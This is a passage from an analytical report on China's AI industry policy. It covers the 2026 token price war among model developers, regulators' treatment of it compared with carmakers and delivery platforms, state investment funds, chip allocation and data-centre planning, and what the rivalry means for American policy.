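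The two agencies then issued a common method for identifying below-cost sales on 10 September 2026. Investigators start with what the company spends to make the product. If they can't calculate that, they use the industry's average cost, reduced by some percentage, according to Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026). Suppose a panel maker sells at 90 yuan and keeps no usable accounts. If the industry average is 110 yuan and the reduction is 10 per cent (an invented figure), the threshold is 99 yuan and the company is selling below cost. Industry associations calculate the average under official supervision, and provincial authorities help to apply the rules, the Hong Kong China News Agency reported.

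The method covers only manufacturers. The notice's title refers to "important industrial products", and *China Sets Cost Rules to Curb Industrial Price Wars* (Yu, 2026) describes the method as a framework for judging whether manufacturers sell below cost. So when DeepSeek and MiniMax cut their prices in 2026, regulators had no equivalent method for tokens.

Extending limits on below-cost pricing to tokens would require regulators to decide whether research counts as a cost. Zhipu's 2025 revenue comfortably covered the cost of serving its customers, but all the costs behind its loss that year came to about seven and a half times its revenue. Counting all of them would in effect require start-ups to stop training models or charge prices that nobody would pay.

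#### Pressure without a court case

Chinese regulators can also act without a settled legal case, as they did over food delivery. Alibaba, JD.com and Meituan spent 80 to 100 billion yuan on subsidies in their 2025 delivery war, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國官方釋出禁打補貼戰訊號 3大外送平台股價跟漲* (2026). The market regulator called in delivery companies that May and again in July. In January 2026 the State Council's antitrust office opened an inquiry, and officials went into the companies. The regulator later reposted a state newspaper's commentary arguing that the delivery war should end. Meituan's shares rose nearly 14 per cent that day because investors took the repost as an order to stop.

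This was a price war in a service, fought partly by Alibaba, which also sells models, and regulators intervened before they had finished amending the Price Law. They could have sent the same kind of signal about token prices, even if a formal dumping case against a model developer would probably have been difficult.

### What officials told AI companies

Officials have explicitly criticised disorderly competition in AI, but among provinces. At a briefing on the AI+ plan in August 2025, Zhang Kailin of the planning commission promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach" (Fortune, 2025). Zhang wanted provinces to build on local strengths and complement one another. At the same briefing, the commission said it would continue to issue compute vouchers, according to the South China Morning Post, which suggests it was not warning against cheap AI.

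#### The February 2026 summons

The market regulator's summons of 13 February 2026 looks more like an intervention in the price war, and some press accounts describe it as one. The regulator called in Alibaba, Douyin, Baidu, Tencent, JD.com, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale, Alibaba's fast-delivery service. Its statement told them to obey the laws on unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and e-commerce, and to bring their promotional campaigns into line, according to *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition* (Cheng, 2026). *The State Administration for Market Regulation interviewed platform companies* (Wallstreetcn, 2026) gives the purpose as the healthy development of the "platform economy". Neither account of the statement mentions AI. *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (Bao, 2026) treats the meeting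 as the third intervention in a year, after the two on food delivery.

Some foreign reports gave AI a much larger role. The Russian site vc.ru, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the regulator had told technology platforms and AI companies to end involution, and added that free chatbots and cheap APIs were examples of the same strategy. The Kyrgyz news agency 24.kg also mentioned falling AI prices, but noted that discounts were not formally banned.

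The law firm CMS's *China regulatory update* (2026) suggests a third reading, that the meeting may have been about AI "red envelopes", the cash gifts companies used to promote their AI services before Chinese New Year. The choice of companies makes this plausible, because the delivery war alone does not explain the presence of Baidu and Tencent, which were not among its three main spenders. API prices are an unlikely subject. The regulator did not call in Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot or DeepSeek, and if it had been worried about API prices, it would hardly have left out the company that started the price war. It also summoned ByteDance under the name of Douyin, its video and shopping app, rather than Volcano Engine, the unit that sells Doubao tokens to businesses.

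The summons therefore concerned promotions, possibly including those for AI apps, rather than token prices. Four months later, Jiang found that the price war was deepening.

#### Later meetings and fines

Officials had further chances to object. The Beijing city regulator called in five shopping platforms in June, but this was about a mid-year sale, according to Lu's *Beijing Watchdog Tells Alibaba, JD.Com, Other E-Commerce Giants to Fix 618 Campaign* (2026). On 25 June the national regulator met the heads of seven companies from AI and other fields to hear about obstacles to fair competition. 钛媒体's *市场监管总局召开2026年第二次企业公平竞争座谈会* (2026) reports a discussion of enforcement and market barriers but no warning about prices. For another such meeting on 28 October, Yicai lists companies from internet platforms, cars and medicine but doesn't name AI.

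The largest fines of the year did not concern tokens either. Zhang mentions 3.6 billion yuan in fines on seven platforms alongside the revision of the Price Law, but the regulator imposed them because the platforms had failed to check the licences of food sellers known as "ghost kitchens". The case against the travel company Trip.com was closer to one about pricing. CMS says that the regulator's January investigation covered alleged predatory pricing and forced exclusivity. The authorities later imposed a penalty of 5.179 billion yuan, though the penalty may have rested on other charges.

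No public inquiry or penalty over model prices appears to have followed the summons. Officials may have warned developers in private, but any such warnings achieved little. On 23 October, Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing* reported that Chinese AI companies were still slashing token prices.

### How Beijing treated carmakers

Beijing has been much tougher on carmakers. On 14 January 2026 the industry ministry, the planning commission and the market regulator summoned executives from the main makers of electric and hybrid cars. The three agencies promised to investigate costs more closely and threatened "severe penalties", according to The Business Times' *Beijing warns carmakers as price war escalates* (2026).

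Formal rules for carmakers followed on 12 February, the day before the internet companies were summoned. The Straits Times' *China bans below-cost car sales to end prolonged price war* (2026) describes them as a ban on selling below total cost, which includes administration, finance and sales as well as factory costs. The regulator also stopped carmakers from pushing dealers into loss-making sales, and encouraged car-buying websites to report abnormally low prices. The ban may be narrower than this, since the wording quoted by Fortune (2026) covers below-cost prices meant to "squeeze out competitors or monopolize the market". A carmaker that sold at a loss only to keep its factory busy might have a defence.

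The January warning did not stop the discounts. By mid-January nearly all of the ten largest carmakers had started new promotions, and BMW had cut prices on more than 30 models. BYD improved several hybrids without raising their prices, which gives buyers more for their money but is hard for an inspector to call a price cut. AI developers could do the same by releasing a better model at the old price. In September the authorities extended the campaign to carmakers' conduct overseas with 20 provisions, including a call to base prices on costs, according to CCPIT's *China sets guidelines to curb price wars among automakers overseas* (2026).

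Beijing also intervened in industries other than cars. Four agencies met battery makers in January and again in April, citing an instruction from Xi on involution in the industry at the second meeting, 聯合新聞網 reported. They also discussed a list of forbidden forms of competition. In the solar industry, regulators combined the new cost standards with tighter limits on energy use to push out inefficient producers, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026).

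Carmakers' discounts after the January meeting support Lin's argument that Beijing struggles to impose order on companies, but the token price war does not, because there is no public sign that officials tried to stop it.

### Why model developers had an easier time

One possible reason is that cheap tokens help Beijing reach its targets for AI adoption. Officials who subsidise the use of models have little reason to complain about lower prices. But Beijing has also spent years encouraging people to buy electric cars, and carmakers still faced cost investigations. The adoption targets probably made officials less inclined to interfere, but they cannot be the whole explanation.

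Another possible explanation is that costs really fell, so there was less to punish. 雷 (2026) argues in *Token价格分化，豆包加速商业化* that developers paid for the 2024 cuts mainly with company money, while the leading developers' cuts in 2026 came mostly from better engineering. Xiaomi published details of the methods behind its May 2026 price cut. It said that 93 per cent of its input now came from the cache, so it had to process only about a fourteenth of what customers sent. The maximum cut of 99 per cent applied to one specification, and Xiaomi also stopped charging different rates for inputs of different lengths. These details make the 99 per cent figure easier to believe, though they don't prove that Xiaomi covers its costs.

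If 雷 is right, the price cuts most likely to count as dumping came in 2024. The government promised to deal comprehensively with cutthroat competition in its March 2025 work report, and the new cost method came only in September 2026. By the time regulators were actively looking for below-cost sales, the best examples among model developers were two years old. But 雷 generalizes too much about 2024, since DeepSeek probably made money on V2.

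Regulators may also have been slow to catch up with a new industry. The limits of the September method and the unfinished Price Law are good evidence of this and help explain why no developer faced a dumping case. But the regulator summoned food-delivery companies within months of their price war, even though it had no method for calculating the cost of a delivery. More than two years after the token price war began in May 2024, officials had apparently not raised it with developers in public.

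Officials also had little reason to make the model price war a priority because it did less harm than the others, and this probably explains more than the other reasons. The commentary that the regulator reposted blamed the delivery war for pulling down consumer prices and forcing restaurants to cut quality. Carmakers demanded discounts from suppliers and paid them late, and car sales in January were nearly a fifth lower than a year earlier. Battery factories were using less than 40 per cent of their capacity. Cheap tokens mostly help the businesses that buy them, and by 2026 good chips were scarce and average token prices were rising.

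That could change as the losses reach more people. Mint reported that by late October Zhipu's shares had fallen 81 per cent from their June high and MiniMax's had dropped below their IPO price. Zhipu's owners include several city investment funds, so its troubles also cost the state money.

### Which claim survives

The evidence suggests that Beijing tolerated the price war among large-model developers, but only in the sense that officials knew about it and left it alone while acting against price wars in other industries. They could at least have warned developers publicly, as they warned carmakers and delivery companies. They probably held back because the price cuts were doing little visible harm and made AI cheaper to adopt, but no known document records a decision to leave developers alone.

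This falls well short of supporting the second view. Someone planning a competition for AGI would have worried about the developers' research budgets, but none of the officials' reported statements on competition mentions them. Beijing also did not tolerate the provinces' duplication in the same way, because the planning commission openly criticised the duplication, though it kept offering the vouchers that cities copy from one another.

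The rules against unreasonably low prices that Shu Wei promised may show whether Beijing has tolerated the price war as a policy or only because stopping it was a low priority. If the regulator extends the rules to services but exempts AI, tolerance will be an explicit policy.

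## Where the state has concentrated money, chips and people

Beijing could have left token prices alone and still run an AGI project, because such a project needs money, chips and researchers far more than it needs orderly prices. Official plans can support several readings, but there is less room for argument over who received the chips. A government with a single national project would probably do most of the following:

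- choose one team, or a very few, and tell other capable groups to join them or keep out of the way
- put most of the country's best chips at those teams' disposal, whoever had paid for them
- assign researchers to the work instead of leaving companies to bid for them
- set a goal with a date
- keep the work secret.

Secrecy is a poor test of whether China has a national AGI project, because outsiders cannot tell a well-hidden project from no project. A target date could also exist only in internal papers. The choice of teams and the movement of chips and people are harder to hide, because a project that took most of the best chips and researchers would visibly weaken the commercial developers.

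### What the national funds have bought

The industry and finance ministries set up the 60-billion-yuan National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund in January 2025. Its main backer is the "Big Fund", the state's semiconductor investment fund, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek slated to draw 50 billion yuan in maiden fundraising, sources say*. In October 2026 Wei Wei, head of the industry ministry's science and technology department, said the AI fund had backed a batch of projects, 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) reported. He did not name the projects or give amounts.

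A trade newsletter used company registrations and press reports to count about 16 deals in 21 months (*中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计*, 2026). Their disclosed value was 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund. Four of the deals were in companies that build large models.

| Company | Main AI products | The fund's investment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | language models | 0.28 per cent, for about 0.98 billion yuan |
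| Moonshot | language models | part of a $3.5 billion round; its own payment is not public |
| Kling, owned by Kuaishou | video generation | about 1.14 per cent, for 1.4 billion yuan |
| iFlytek | speech and language models | 0.80 per cent |

The Kling figure may be too high. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) names a second investor in the same agreements, so the fund may have paid only part of the sum. The newsletter says the fund led Moonshot's round, but *‘키미 K3 흥행’ 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다* (민, 2026), citing Bloomberg, describes it only as one of the main investors.

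The fund's other investments include robot makers, a security company and small chip firms. In July 2026 it bought into Aijie Kexin, a three-year-old chip designer whose registered capital rose by only about 2.4 per cent when the fund and any other new investors came in, according to 每经网's *国家人工智能产业基金入股艾捷科芯* (2026).

At the disclosed rate, the fund would need more than nineteen years to invest its 60 billion yuan, but it is due to last thirteen. The real rate must be faster, because the disclosed total leaves out the payment to Moonshot. Even so, the spending is too slow for a crash programme. The whole fund is also modest beside the roughly 156 billion yuan that DeepSeek alone raised in 2026.

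The matching rule is also poorly suited to a single project. If a province must put up its own money to get national capital, the investment goes where a provincial government has cash and wants to spend it. By contrast, the US government did not ask Tennessee to pay half the cost of the Manhattan Project's uranium plants.

The state's other technology funds are even more scattered. According to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, managers of national guidance funds, which channel state capital into favoured industries, usually leave investment decisions to regional governments or private venture firms. Within a year of the AI fund's launch, the planning commission and the finance ministry launched a 100 billion yuan guidance fund and divided it into three regional parts, which have since signed more than 25 deals in chips, quantum technology, medicine, AI and other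 fields.

According to Wang, state investors supplied 82 per cent of new commitments to Chinese venture funds in 2024, partly because American and Chinese rules had driven foreign and private money away. Chen (2026) makes a similar point about technology as a whole in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. State shareholders are therefore common in Chinese start-ups of all kinds, and finding one in an AI company is weak evidence of a national AGI push.

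The 1 trillion yuan that the Bank of China promised for AI is harder to trace, because banks mostly lend and loans don't appear in shareholder registers. Since banks expect repayment, they also have a reason to prefer established borrowers with something to sell.

### DeepSeek's second round

The strongest evidence of concentration is DeepSeek's second funding round, which closed in November 2026 at 105.5 billion yuan. According to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, state investors supplied more than a fifth of the money. That is at least 21 billion yuan. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the state investors include some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) cites registration records showing that the state-owned phone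 company China Mobile contributed about 7.7 per cent of the round. That is about 8 billion yuan, more than the national AI fund's disclosed spending on all its companies.

The state did not get control in return. The new investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, so a fifth of the partnership is about 3.5 per cent of the company. Liang Wenfeng kept about 67 per cent, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*, and a company he controls manages the partnership. Most of the investors have no vote. Some state investors stayed out because they would not accept this structure, and those that joined could negotiate few of the terms.

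The national AI fund, which kept its vote in the first round, is also exempt from that round's lock-up, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, citing The Information. With 0.28 per cent of the vote, the fund cannot outvote Liang, who has 67 per cent, but its vote may give it a right to information that others lack.

The press had expected the Big Fund to lead DeepSeek's first round, but Jiang reported in June that it did not. If the government had picked DeepSeek as its national laboratory, it would hardly have accepted a minor role in both rounds. It could still give DeepSeek orders without owning shares, since it controls licences, chip imports and passports.

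State money has also gone to DeepSeek's rivals. China Mobile had already joined a $2 billion funding round for Moonshot led by Meituan, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup chinezesc de inteligență artificială a ajuns să valoreze 20 miliarde*. In July, a vehicle of the national social security fund also became a Moonshot shareholder, according to registration records in *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026). Cities already own part of Zhipu and StepFun, so public investors now hold shares in at least four competing language-model developers.

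The chip industry has received far more. By Wang's figures, the Big Fund raised 687 billion yuan over three phases, with 138.7 billion in the first, 204 billion in the second and 344 billion in the third. The AI fund's 60 billion came from the third phase, according to the newsletter's tally. That leaves more than ten times as much for semiconductors as the AI fund has, and the AI fund buys chip companies too.

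### Which chips, and for whom

Some of Beijing's clearest orders have been about chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Two months later Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign ones.

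The limits on H200 imports are part of the same policy, but officials made exceptions. According to Reuters, in January 2026 they cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, and gave DeepSeek conditional approval. Far fewer chips may have arrived than were approved. The approvals are a rare public example of officials deciding which companies may have scarce chips, and they chose several competitors at once.

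Officials have also pressed developers to use Huawei's chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek, the country's best-known developer, to train the successor to its R1 model on Huawei's Ascend processors. Persistent technical problems delayed the work, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascends for running the model. The episode suggests that officials may have cared more about independence from American suppliers than about reaching AGI soon, since otherwise they would probably have let DeepSeek train on whatever chips worked.

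By April 2026 DeepSeek had given Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to V4 so that Huawei could adapt its chips, according to 陳, who relays a Fortune report in *DeepSeek註冊資本大增50%！梁文鋒持股從1%變34%*. In the autumn the two companies began developing programming tools for Ascend chips together, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to cooperate, since it was short of chips and Huawei was the supplier that could promise more. Chinese makers' share of the domestic AI chip market had risen from 30 per cent in 2024 to 41 per cent.

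#### How much is pooled

In July 2026 the planning commission announced that the first cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips was in operation, according to 鉅亨網's *中國AI大模型全球下載突破百億次* (2026). This weakens one of the best points made by ChinaTalk's Skeptic, who had contrasted American clusters of that size with Chinese plans for 1,024 chips. The cluster is also ten times the size that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology considers necessary for training a very large model. But the number of chips doesn't measure their speed, and Chinese chips have generally been slower than Nvidia's best.

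The commission also said that the country's AI computing power was 2.8 times what it had been a year earlier. The industry ministry had put the earlier figure at 788 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), so the total by June 2026 was about 2,200 exaflops. The new cluster would have 100 exaflops if each of its chips could do a petaflop, which is a generous assumption.

100 ÷ 2,200 ≈ 4.5 per cent

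The largest cluster of Chinese chips that the government has announced holds less than a twentieth of the country's AI computing power. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which compete with one another, had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei chips, according to people 陳 cites. Together, those orders are at least twice the size of the cluster.

By the same arithmetic, a hidden cluster of 10,000 petaflop chips would use less than half a per cent of the national total, too little for outsiders to notice. A secret project on the scale of the leading commercial developers would be harder to hide. Those developers did run short of chips in 2026, but the surge in token use is enough to explain the shortage.

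### The national computing network

Eastern Data, Western Computing is the clearest case of Beijing deciding where computing power should go. In February 2022 the planning commission and three other central bodies approved eight hub regions and ten data-centre clusters within them. Four of the hubs are in the poorer north and west (Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou), and the others are around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta, and in the Chengdu–Chongqing area. The planners later set a target for the hubs to host at least 60 per cent of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025.

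The programme divides work by how soon the results are needed. A bank in Shanghai needs an immediate answer about a card payment, so that work stays near the coast. Backups, film rendering and model training can run where electricity is cheaper and the air is cooler. If a Shanghai company trained a model in Inner Mongolia on 100 terabytes of data, sending the data over a dedicated 10-gigabit-per-second line would take about 22 hours. Training would take several weeks, and the finished model, at perhaps one terabyte, would come back in under a quarter of an hour. The distance would add about a day, and the company would pay western electricity prices for the whole run.

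This is ordinary planning, because the central government chose the hubs itself instead of waiting for provinces to compete for the role. Local copying continued, as in Shaanxi, but governors outside the hubs now have a weaker case for building giant data centres.

The programme sets where computing should happen but not who should own it. DeepSeek plans to build its huge new data centre in Inner Mongolia, where planners want data centres built, but it will own the chips and presumably use them to compete with Moonshot and Alibaba. The network can therefore move the whole industry's machines west without combining companies' work.

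### Researchers and foreign deals

The state has restricted travel by some AI researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities, fearing that travellers might reveal confidential information or be detained, had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Other press reports in March said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These reports rest on unnamed sources, and nobody has published a written rule.

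Travel limits keep knowledge in the country but don't determine which problems researchers work on. The government doesn't assign researchers to laboratories, so they still change employers for money, and companies compete to keep them. According to 陳, DeepSeek sought outside investors in 2026 partly because a market price for its shares would help it retain its core staff.

The state has acted more firmly on foreign ownership. At the end of 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, which makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. The Chinese authorities reviewed the sale and reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving China during the review. In April 2026 the planning commission's security-review office prohibited the sale and ordered the parties to undo it. By October Manus had separated from Meta and raised $500 million, as Peng recorded. Since April, strategically important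 AI companies have also needed approval before taking American investment, according to *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026), an Indonesian report based on one in Fortune.

The Manus case is evidence that Beijing can make technology companies obey, since officials reversed a purchase by one of the world's richest companies after the seller had left the country. But their aim was to keep Manus out of American ownership, and they did not then tell its engineers to join a Chinese laboratory.

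### No merger and no appointed champion

No merger among the leading developers had been announced by late November 2026, and no government body had named any of them the country's AGI team. Reuters calls DeepSeek China's "national AI champion", but that is a journalist's phrase, not an official title.

Ministries still hold contests when they want particular work done. In July 2026 the industry ministry and six other bodies invited bids for 24 tasks in six fields, including AI, humanoid robots and computing power, and promised to judge bidders more on their technology than on their size or number of patents, according to 민. No published plan gives a date for AGI. DeepSeek has continued to publish its models and its methods for running them, which a secret national laboratory would be unlikely to do.

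Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba each still train their own large general models, at great expense, and sell them to the same customers. The state might be able to direct them without merging them, through the kind of informal instructions China has long used. But if officials are dividing the work among these companies, the division has not yet appeared in their products.

### Coordination in hardware and rivalry in models

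Beijing directs hardware much more than model development. It decides which foreign chips may enter the country, funds Chinese ones, and chooses where the largest data centres are built. It takes small stakes in model developers, limits their foreign ownership and controls public release, but lets them choose their own models, prices and staff.

Ease of control may explain part of the difference, but not all of it. Chips cross a border and data centres need land and electricity, so officials can intervene there, whereas a model is a file that a few hundred people can produce in an office. But a government able to undo the sale of Manus could surely have pushed two Shanghai-funded developers, Zhipu and StepFun, into a joint laboratory, and it did not. The main reason is probably that officials regard dependence on American chips as a serious weakness and rivalry between model developers as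 tolerable, or even useful.

This weakens Lin's account of a government struggling to impose order, even if provinces evade parts of the data-centre plan. Chan's and Brookings's accounts fit better because they can explain strict control of chips and loose control of models as a policy of self-reliance and wide use, without an AGI goal. But their claim that nobody is pooling resources no longer holds, because the country now has a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips and state investors have put over 20 billion yuan into one developer in a single round.

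The state's shares in rival developers are the best evidence so far for a state-run competition, but the national AI fund bought into DeepSeek and Moonshot after both had succeeded, alongside private investors and at the same prices. In Nelson's example, the Air Force pays for prototypes before anyone knows which will work. Chinese state investors can do this when they want to. For example, China Mobile's investment fund, which specialises in the company's supply chain, has invested in nine quantum-computing firms that between them use almost every leading method, from superconducting circuits to trapped ions, according to the newsletter's tally. The national AI fund's language-model investments don't cover such a range of methods, because DeepSeek and Moonshot build broadly similar models.

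The hardware record is the strongest evidence for Johnson's account. Huawei, DeepSeek, the planners and the state funds are now working together on Chinese computing power, much as the phrase "new national system" suggests, and an AGI push would need that computing power first. A push for self-reliance or for AI in every factory would need it too, so the best way to distinguish them is to look at who uses the largest machines. Reserving the 100,000-chip cluster for months of training by one or two laboratories would look like an AGI push, while renting it out by the hour to factories, hospitals and thirty model developers would look like the adoption policy that officials have described since 2025. The planning commission's July announcement, as 鉅亨網 reported it, named neither the cluster's owner nor its users.

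## Does the rivalry slow Chinese developers, and what follows for American policy

People in Washington argue about whether China has an AGI push mainly because of what the United States might do in response. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a panel that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, lists this proposal first among the ten recommendations they considered most important. Axios (2025) described a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China.

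The commissioners wanted Congress to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts. They also wanted AI equipment to get the top priority rating for defence orders, which would require suppliers to fill those orders before others. Despite its name, the programme would pay several companies at once, making it more like a state-run competition than a single national project.

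The proposal rested on the claims in the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) that the Party under Xi was tightening its top-down control of innovation and that China was advancing rapidly in AI. A country can advance quickly without coordination, so evidence against the first claim doesn't weaken the second.

The commission had little evidence of coordination towards AGI. Its examples of national projects included the atomic bomb that China developed in 1964 and a state research programme from 1986. These show that China can concentrate on a goal, but none of the chapter's key findings mentions a Chinese AGI programme, and the commission put the United States ahead in AI models. Since then, Chinese developers have kept competing with one another while the state has concentrated on chips and data centres. The claim about speed has held up better than the claim about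 coordination, but the question remains whether Chinese developers are fast in spite of their rivalry or partly because of it.

### Chips, profits and researchers

Chinese developers have too few chips, and competition divides the ones they have. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that when MiniMax released M4 in December 2026, its founder, Yan Junjie, rated the model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power.

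A merged laboratory could train a larger model. Suppose, for illustration, that leading developers quadruple the compute behind their biggest models every year. Four equal Chinese companies that pooled their training chips would then make a one-time gain equal to one year of that growth. Their models would improve by less than they do in a normal year, because some of a normal year's progress comes from better methods. China would also give up whatever protection it gets from having four separate teams.

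The shortage of chips seems to matter more than their division among companies. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) called China's allocation of chips among companies inefficient, but treated American-led export controls as a limit that even massive state support could hardly overcome. In its November 2026 report, the USCC also blamed the remaining gap in computing power mainly on those controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC story. RAND added that scarce compute forces companies to choose between better models now and independence from foreign suppliers later. DeepSeek faced that choice when it tried to train on Huawei's chips, and would have faced it even without domestic competitors.

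Price cuts could slow research by leaving developers with too little money. Rob Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said that Chinese providers were "trapped in a brutal price war" and were putting market share ahead of profit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’*. So far, investors have made up the difference. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan in its second round, and ByteDance can pay for models out of its other businesses. Zhipu and MiniMax are more exposed because their shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, which makes it harder to raise money by issuing new ones. If one of them had to stop training large models, its researchers and chips might go to a stronger company.

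Lin writes that companies including ByteDance and Tencent have also hired researchers from rivals, in some cases offering millions, and that all of China's leading developers are within a two-hour flight of one another. Lin accepts that a competitive job market has benefits.

Poaching could still hurt China over several years, since a company has little reason to train newcomers who will soon leave. In the short run, a researcher who moves from DeepSeek to Tencent still works on Chinese models, and brings knowledge that DeepSeek may never have published. The move may delay a project at DeepSeek, but Lin names no model that poaching delayed, so there is little sign yet that it has slowed the country as a whole.

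### Copying and cost-cutting

Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an Asia Society essay, that Chinese developers usually publish detailed papers with their major models. When one developer finds a cheaper way to run a model, the others can use it in their next release, so publication gives separate companies some of the benefits of a merger.

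American companies can read the same papers and download the same models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. But the leading American developers keep their best models private, so Chinese companies gain less from them, at least by legitimate means.

Some Chinese developers have also trained models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way. Citing federal investigations, the committees' chairmen say major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs.

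Graylin doubts that copying explains most of the progress. More than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers come from researchers in China, and about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. Graylin also says that nearly all laboratories distil their own models and other people's. The investigations are good evidence that extraction happened, but they don't show how much it contributed to Chinese progress. If it contributed a great deal, Chinese developers may be better at following closely than at overtaking, and their speed would owe less to domestic competition.

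Competition gives developers a strong reason to cut costs. The team behind M4 redesigned the model so that only about 0.2 per cent of the data enters the calculations, and it used solid-state drives directly in computation. Yan claimed that overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months, which is the company's own figure. Any developer short of chips would want the same savings, but one with no rivals would lose fewer customers if it took a year longer to achieve them.

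Having several strong developers also makes China less dependent on any one of them. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing, told the Los Angeles Times that DeepSeek's success in January 2025 had looked exceptional, whereas the releases of 2026 suggested "a repeatable system". Moonshot and DeepSeek may have survived because they were already strong, so their success does not show that competition strengthened them. Studying only the survivors also leaves out what the failed companies spent.

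The United States also reached the frontier with several competing developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train similar models for the same customers, and few people think this shows that America is slow or lacks ambition. Rivalry alone therefore cannot explain why China is behind.

### The releases of summer 2026

The Los Angeles Times counted five important Chinese releases in eight weeks, four of them language models and the fifth ByteDance's video generator, Seedance 2.5. The table shows how they did. Kimi K3's index score comes from the Artificial Analysis figures that Khaleej Times reported.

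| Model | Developer | Reported result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | highest-ranked open model in the world when it came out in June | ranking not named |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 57 on an index of ability, against 50 for V4 Flash | Artificial Analysis |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | appeared to match or exceed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | benchmarks not named |
| V4 Flash | DeepSeek | $0.03 for a complex task, against $3.15 for Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis |

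The claim for Qwen3.8-Max is the boldest and has the least support. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that Fable 5 still ranked first on several leaderboards at the end of August, although the Chinese models were approaching it on many tasks. A Chinese entrepreneur in Los Angeles told Liu that GLM-5.2 was as good as Claude for about 70 per cent of his daily work, but a video creator in Chengdu still found Claude smarter at complex coding.

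Sales figures are also mixed. On OpenRouter, where developers buy access to many companies' models, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in the month to August were Chinese. But customers spent more on American models, and Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories.

Token counts favour cheap models. GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens and Claude Sonnet 5 costs $10. A customer who spent $440 on each would get 100 million tokens from GLM-5.2 and 44 million from Sonnet 5, and would appear in token statistics to strongly prefer the Chinese model.

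Still, four separate companies came close to matching the best American models in a single summer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that duplicated work has crippled Chinese AI. A merged Chinese laboratory might have done better, but nobody can test that.

### How many months behind

Analysts often measure the gap by how many months a Chinese model takes to match an American model's ability, and the figure depends on which ability they test. In the spring of 2026, before the summer releases, Graylin wrote that the gap between the two countries' leading models had shrunk from 12–14 months to 2–3 months, but didn't say who made the estimate or with which tests.

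The House chairmen wrote that people can no longer assume Chinese models are six months behind in critical areas of national security, above all cybersecurity. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That five-month gap is close to six, so the example supports the chairmen's alarm about Zhipu releasing such a model openly more than their claim that the gap had closed.

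The American developer, which the chairmen don't name, also competes with Zhipu. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most capable open model yet at cyber tasks. This supports the general picture, but a ranking of open models can't show how far Zhipu's model is from private American ones.

American companies also hold back some of their strongest models, such as Mythos Preview, so comparing only models that anybody can buy makes the Chinese developers look closer than they are. A gap of a few months fits the available figures, but neither the chairmen nor Graylin cites an independent body that ran the same tests on both countries' models over several years. In June 2025, RAND made a vaguer forecast that has held up well so far. It expected China to remain "at least a close second", thanks to private competition as well as state investment.

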